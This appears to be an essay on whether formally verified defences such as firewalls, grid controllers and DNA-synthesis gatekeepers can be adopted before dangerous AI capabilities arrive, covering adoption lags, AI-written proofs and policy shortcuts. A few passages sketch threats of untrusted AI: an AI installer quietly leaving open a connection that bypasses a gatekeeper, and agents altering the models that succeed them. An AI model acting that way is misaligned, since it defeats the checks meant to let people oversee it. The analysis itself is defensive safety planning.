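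The 17-year limit also depends on the discount rate, and it becomes about 91 years at the 1 per cent rate that Dalrymple tests elsewhere in the appendix. A government that plans for future generations might accept such a rate, but investors would not.

Even within the limit, each developer has to trust the other to wait, because racing is still the better choice if the other races. At 10 years and 16.9 per cent, waiting is the better choice only for a developer that is at least 57 per cent sure the other will wait too. A developer that is 80 per cent sure would accept a wait of up to about 14.6 years, rather than 17.4.

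The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts lives as well as money and favors a shorter wait. His working paper (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that the best course for people alive now is often to move quickly to general AI and then pause only briefly before full deployment. A government that accepted his argument would reject a 15-year wait and would not be reckless by its own standards.

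The limit on $T$ is how long rivals will accept lower returns, counted from the day they agree to hold back. It is separate from the forecast date of general AI, which is when somebody could build the dangerous system if nobody held back. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explicitly forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If the developers reach no agreement, the forecast date is the deadline. If they agree and keep their word, the tools must instead be in use before the developers' patience runs out.

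Dalrymple labels the time axis of his chart as years of research and development. But the developers lose income until the defences are in use, so $T$ has to cover the adoption lag as well:

$$r + L \le T.$$

If the decisive defences have the firewall's six-year adoption lag, a 17-year limit leaves 11 years for research and a 14-year limit leaves 8. If they have the grid controller's 12-year lag, those limits leave about 5 and 2 years, respectively.

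### Mistakes that make a schedule look safer

The most common mistake is to add up medians. Delays are skewed, since a step can overrun by years but can't take less than zero time. If three independent steps each take two years with probability 60 per cent and six years with probability 40 per cent, the median of each is two years, so a planner who adds the medians gets six. But the chance of finishing all three steps in six years is only 22 per cent, and the median total is ten years.

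Forecasts of the deadline are skewed in the same direction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecaster Brendan Halstead judged his model too confident and lowered its probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70 per cent to 60. The median is still before 2030, and a fifth of the probability falls after January 2035. Waiting for more data may not narrow the range. The AI Futures Project has said that it might become less certain if progress is slow, because the probability would spread over more years. The late tail is no reason for a planner to delay, since a deadline that could fall in 2040 could also fall in 2028.

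Another mistake is to count the lag from the proof, which leaves out the years spent on a working demonstration. The opposite mistake is to start counting too late. CompCert's lag to its published use in nuclear plants looks like nine years when counted from 2009, when the compiler was largely complete, but only three when counted from the first commercial licences. A planner who uses the lag from a past case has to check which starting point it was counted from.

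The share of operators that must have the tool changes the answer as much as either of these. Suppose a fixed proportion of the remaining operators install the firewall each month, so that 95 per cent have it after five years. Half will have it after about 14 months. Including product development, the lag is a little over two years for half the operators and six years for nearly all of them. Planning for half might be enough for grid controllers, but for firewalls it leaves half the hospitals, banks and power companies open to attack.

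## Shortening the delay, and what to do if a tool will be late

A verified firewall that takes six years to reach its users can't protect them from a danger expected next spring. But the six-year estimate is based on how people behave now, and some causes of the delay can be changed. The one that has changed most since 2025 is the labour of writing proofs.

### AI that writes the proofs

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, and labour on that scale kept formal verification out of most software. AI has begun to change this. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the American verification firm Galois, reported that Anthropic's coding agent could already complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project.

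In 2026 Anthropic had a team of AI agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language whose checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows. People had expected this to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens (word fragments), which would cost $150,000 at $25 per million. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded on a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, with only occasional instructions from the researcher in charge.

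Results on ordinary software followed in October. *Fuzzing* tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the verification firm Theorem turned each of the existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into a mathematical statement, roughly that the compiled program exits normally on every input. Claude then proved the statements. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, and that the work exposed hundreds of errors the fuzz tests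 had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor family that few servers use. Most servers have x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. On 30 October, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented what his company believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 Linux program.

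A proof about a design doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose memory rules have a proof but whose compiler does not. The result closest to a product that people use closed this gap for Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved the main security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's reference library, using agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Other code has been harder to verify. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that researchers from Columbia University and the security firm CertiK tried 149 small programs for graphics processors, proved 83 correct and exposed 38 bugs.

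Faster proofs shorten only the time spent on proof. Suppose a tool takes six years to go from the start of research to wide use, and one of those years is spent on proof. AI that proves ten times faster would cut that year to about five weeks, which brings the total to 5.1 years. Even instant proofs would save only another five weeks.

The saving is bigger when customers are waiting for a proof that fits their equipment. Makers of 64-bit Arm devices had to wait for a correctness proof of seL4 on their processors, which came 15 years after the original proof. Each electricity network also needs its own certificate, and a new one after every change. AI could plausibly shorten these waits to weeks.

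If the number of proofs grew quickly while the number of installations stayed flat, that would be a sign that this remedy is failing. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* already describes a similar situation, in which proof is becoming abundant while verified systems remain rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another.

### Somebody still has to read the specification

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people must check themselves, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. At 100 lines an hour, one expert would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them. Without the checker, the expert would have to read all 6.5 million lines, which would take more than 30 years. AI can't safely do the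 remaining 260 hours of reading if the point is to avoid trusting the AI.

Errors in a statement are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. That mistake would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. OpenAI published 290 mathematical results in October 2026 with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, the statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed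 to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

The cryptography company Succinct had the same trouble at a smaller scale. Its engineers report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a mistake in the trusted part had weakened one of their theorems. They found most such problems only after building an auditing tool, which they recommend building early. The whole verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper it checked.

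Most software has no specification to audit, as Mike Dodds argues in his 2025 Galois essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. This helps to explain which projects moved fastest in 2026. Anthropic could cover 123 libraries in a few weeks because "the program doesn't crash" is nearly the same specification for all of them, and the fuzz tests already contained it. A firewall's owner, by contrast, has to write down which traffic is legitimate. A grid company has to decide which unknowns to allow for and how many blackouts are acceptable, and then persuade a regulator. In the current ARIA thesis, Ammann expects that as proof scales up, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. One strand of the programme therefore builds tools to show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions, and another studies how the people affected should help decide the level of risk.

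The checking program also needs monitoring, since researchers found soundness bugs in Lean's checker in August 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them under heavy supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. That checker can check Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds, so using it to recheck a certificate adds little time.

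Skilled auditors are expensive and scarce. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* urges philanthropists to pay for more experts and for ways to let each one secure more systems, starting with an international fellowship to train people rapidly. People trained that quickly will still lack experience with power systems or hospitals. Planners can track how long finished proofs wait for someone to approve their specifications. Approvals that come too quickly are a worse sign than long waits, because an auditor who signs off 26,000 lines in a day hasn't read them.

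### Starting where feedback is faster

ARIA responded to the shrinking timetable by changing sector. In his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple put the verified firewall first because it would bring feedback and have an effect sooner. An engineer can test a new firewall by attacking it the day it is finished, whereas a grid controller may have to wait for a cold winter to be tested. Dalrymple also expected AI to carry out long research tasks by itself, and wanted tools that would let people oversee the work.

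In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann starts with cybersecurity, leaves energy, transport and medical devices until the tools mature, and plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious because nobody can forecast AI's progress well. The 2026 funding call is for production-grade security components with machine-checked proofs, on the reasoning that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects, Keystone, which is building verified software for running language models. If that software fails to isolate customers who share a graphics processor, one might see another's queries.

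ARIA gave up a lot to move faster. Guaranteed-safe AI differs from older verification in using a world model that includes uncertain weather, machines and people. A security proof barely tests such a model, because it concerns code running on a processor, which engineers understand well. A successful firewall will therefore be little help to a grid regulator deciding whether to accept a grid controller. The programme also postponed its work with grid companies. Agreeing on the evidence with the regulator is the longest step in the controller's approval, at four years on the middle estimate. Unless somebody else starts those talks, each year of postponement delays the controller by a year.

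The choice also moved effort towards the tool less likely to be in time. A firewall finished in January 2028 has about a 2 per cent chance of being in time, compared with at least 29 per cent for a grid controller. ARIA's decision makes more sense as a way to shorten a period of exposure that is about to begin. Its success will depend on whether hospitals and power companies are running ARIA-funded components when the programme ends in late 2027, since another paper describing a verified prototype wouldn't shorten anyone's exposure.

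### Leaving the decision to fewer people

Windows XP included a firewall when Microsoft released it in October 2001, but users had to turn it on. The Blaster worm spread through unprotected computers in August 2003. A year later, Microsoft turned the firewall on by default in Service Pack 2. By then it had been installed but inactive on millions of machines for almost three years.

Cloud companies can do the same for their customers. On 29 September 2014 Cloudflare switched on free encryption for about two million websites. Where a site's own server had no certificate, the encryption covered only the stretch between the visitor and Cloudflare, which was still better than no encryption.

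In the earlier model of independent decisions, if a thousand operators take two years each on average to decide, the last of them adopts after about 15 years on average. If five suppliers decide for all of them, that average falls to about four and a half years. The same approach might work for DNA, where a few manufacturers could build a gatekeeper into every new synthesis machine, although machines already in use would remain unprotected for years.

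A supplier can change a shared component only if everything that depends on it keeps working, as happened when Firefox adopted the verified library HACL*. Sewell and Pichon (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, point out that the whole industry relies on the same processor designs, compilers, network protocols and operating-system interfaces, and is locked into a vast technical debt. It is harder to get verified software into products with few competitors. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* singles out industrial control software and the software used by small banks and hospitals, because its makers have too little incentive to secure it.

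Central control also means that one mistake can affect many customers at once. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. A supplier should therefore release a gatekeeper in stages, although this loses some of the time that central control saves. The supplier also has to count active gatekeepers, not just installations, because many customers may switch the new default off.

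### Quicker routes through approval and purchase

Vaccines provide the best-documented cases of authorities and buyers hurrying on purpose. The closest precedent for machine-checked proofs comes from French computer security.

| Route | Precedent | Dates | What it didn't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator reads evidence as it arrives | Britain's approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine | First data in October 2020; approval on 2 December, two weeks after the final trial results | The trial, which had to run until enough volunteers had caught the disease |
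| Emergency permission | American authorisation of the same vaccine | Application on 20 November 2020; permission on 11 December; full approval in August 2021 | The evidence needed for full approval |
| A promise to buy before the product is available | Donors' $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries | Promise in February 2007; terms in force in June 2009; first children vaccinated in Nicaragua in December 2010 | Basic research, since an earlier vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000 |
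| Official rules for machine-checked proofs | Requirements from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and the research institute INRIA for security certification with Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq | Published in 2020 | Judging whether the developer has proved the right statement |

A regulator can shorten the delay by reading evidence early, so that some steps overlap. If a grid regulator assessed the proof tools while still settling the criteria, the controller's middle chain would fall from 12 years to 10. The regulator would need staff who understand proofs, and they would spend time on tools that may never reach the market. It might also find it hard to reject a design it had helped to shape. In September 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for delegating too much of the 737 MAX's oversight to Boeing employees. If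 the criteria are still changing at each meeting after a year or two, early involvement has only lengthened the talks.

Emergency permission works best when the authority can easily withdraw it. The American drug regulator authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients in hospital on 28 March 2020 and revoked the permission on 15 June, after the evidence no longer supported its use. A grid company could switch off a controller almost as quickly if it kept its old system and the staff who know it, which would cost money every year. Emergency permission also fits the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to approve an AI system for a limited period. The risk is that an authority keeps renewing a temporary permission without ever getting the evidence needed for a full one.

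A promise to buy a tool reassures developers who fear that nobody will buy it. Such a promise backed the vaccine for Nicaragua's children, which had gained American approval only in February 2010. Poor countries had usually waited much longer for new vaccines. A government could promise a fixed price for the first 500 hospital firewalls that meet a stated test. Writing the test is the hard part, because the buyer has to define the product before it exists, and a loose definition commits public money to a weak tool. If no firm has started work within a year or so, the price is too low or firms don't believe the promise.

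The French rules cover a narrower step, but they show that an authority can write requirements for a machine-checked proof without waiting for a new standard on the whole product. Rocq also checked Anthropic's 180 million lines. An evaluator who accepts such a certificate has to follow only the statement and the assumptions, not the argument. The drawback is dependence on one checker, which a regulator could reduce by requiring two checkers written by different teams. If evaluators accept the certificate but still require all the usual tests, the developer pays for both the proof and the tests.

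### AI that does the adoption work itself

Some people expect general AI to remove the lag, because an AI that can do any office job can write the certification plan, answer the regulator's comments, draft the tender, model the network and train the staff. The table tests this claim by dividing the grid controller's middle chain into work that AI could speed up and time that must pass no matter who does the work. The figures, in years, are guesses.

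| Step | Total | Work | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the regulator what evidence counts | 4 | 2 | 2, for consultation and for rival interests to settle |
| Qualify the proof tools | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, for the authority's decisions |
| Certify the controller | 2 | 1 | 1, for a winter of measurements |
| Purchase and install | 4 | 2 | 2, for the next budget and planned shutdowns |
| Whole chain | 12 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

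If AI does the work ten times faster, the chain takes about 6.2 years. That cuts the lag roughly in half, but almost all of the remaining time is waiting. A government could shorten some of the wait by releasing money outside the normal budget round, but it could not shorten waits that depend on winter.

The claim is stronger for software. An AI agent could test a firewall against every piece of old equipment in a hospital overnight, which would remove one of the main reasons for a slow pilot. The hospital would still have to decide to let it happen. Even the PHP fixes of October 2026 required someone at each organisation or its hosting company to act. Cheaper installation changes little for DNA suppliers who don't want a gatekeeper.

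Very capable AI might persuade officials to reduce bureaucracy, as the AI Futures Project suggests, but the tool is supposed to be in place before people have to rely on such an AI's judgement about which safeguards are unnecessary. Letting an untrusted AI install the tool raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. A certificate protects the operator from a false proof, but it doesn't show whether the installer left open an old remote connection that bypasses the gatekeeper. A person or a separate checking tool has to inspect the connections.

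The claim is weaker still because, on the middle estimates, attackers get free use of a strong hacking model about three years before general AI arrives. AI short of general intelligence can do much of this work sooner, and planners should use it, but they shouldn't assume a lag of zero when setting their deadline because they expect general AI to remove it. A company can measure AI's effect on its own projects by tracking both the hours of staff work and the months between application and decision. If the hours fall sharply but the months stay the same, AI has sped up only the paperwork.

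### Protecting people while the tool is late

Missing the deadline is now by far the most likely outcome for the firewall. Its builders can narrow the tool until it is small enough to finish and install quickly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies this idea to the data centers that run AI models. The design leaves out nearly every nonessential feature, uses formal methods for the most critical components, and accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Developers can build it now with proven technology, but its restrictions would inconvenience ordinary businesses, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

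A narrow firewall could guard one kind of link, such as the connection between a control room and its substations, where few types of message are legitimate and the specification is therefore short. Everyone else would stay exposed, and attackers blocked by the firewall may target them instead. Its developers might also never broaden it, because the customers who cared most would already have it.

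In the meantime, weaker safeguards can cover more people. Companies can install fixes faster, cut unnecessary internet connections and rehearse working without computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole AI security field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and predicts that it will secure a substantial share of vulnerable components without eliminating all risk. For synthetic DNA, a consortium of large suppliers has voluntarily screened orders and customers since 2009. Attacking weak safeguards shows how well they work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Such results show how much a verified gatekeeper could add, but regulators who believe that screening already works will be in no hurry to require one.

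A team can also aim openly for the period after general AI arrives, but this makes sense only if the world can recover from the harm done in the meantime. A hospital can restore its records after a break-in, so a firewall finished in 2032 would still be worth installing. The laboratory gatekeeper would come too late if agents had already altered the models that succeed them. Tools built for the later date should also suit the users they will have by then. Ammann plans ARIA's proof infrastructure around AI agents as the main users, with programs and proofs stored as structured objects instead of text files, so that many agents can search in parallel. Aiming for the later date can hide a failure, because the team no longer has a deadline that falls before the danger and gives it a reason to hurry.

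### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, 63 days later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The first strong open-weight rival in hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became freely available on 4 November, 211 days after Glasswing began.

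Whether such a head start is long enough depends on how fast fixes spread. Suppose, generously, that members had found every flaw and had a fix ready on the first day. If half of the remaining repairs are made every 55 days, as in Verizon's figures, about 45 per cent would still have been outstanding when Fable 5 came out, and about 7 per cent when the Kimi weights were released. The true remainder in November would be higher, because the slowest organisations fall well behind that rate. Finding flaws also takes time, so the real head start was shorter than either interval.

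Glasswing still looks like one of the easiest measures available. It requires no new law or standard, and it lets defenders use the same ability that threatens them. Its main drawback is that a private company decides who gets protection first, and small hospitals benefit only when somebody else fixes the software they use. Fixes can also alert attackers to the flaws, especially if word leaks early, as it did with PHP. A growing backlog of known but unrepaired flaws would mean that the programme is finding flaws faster than people can fix them. The surge in recorded flaws in May 2026 suggests that the problem was not a shortage of discoveries.

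### Moving the deadline

Developers can also slow the danger by delaying new models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model's aims match its developers' intentions. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on AI capabilities.

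The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay in a December response, *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay's length. The effect is small because the other leading companies keep training and Anthropic's own researchers keep working on ideas for the next model. Two or three extra days make little difference to a tool with a six-year adoption lag. At the same ratio, a single company would have to delay for nearly 17 years to postpone dangerous capabilities by one year. The ratio surely wouldn't stay constant over such a period, and a delay shared by all the leading developers would move the date much further.

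The other two measures may matter more for particular tools. The pause on general release keeps Anthropic's newest abilities from misusers, but it doesn't stop them from using a rival's open-weight models. The 14-day wait applies when a new model begins to work on its successors, which is the moment that matters for the laboratory gatekeeper. Two weeks is too short to install a gatekeeper, since that would take between six months and two years, but it could be enough to test a new model against one already in place.

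Delay reduces the company's revenue and its lead over rivals, and it postpones whatever good the next model would do. These losses are easier to justify if the company uses the time for work of lasting value. If Anthropic starts its training run in January with the security and alignment work unfinished, the delay will have pushed the deadline back by a few days and advanced the safeguards by less than that.
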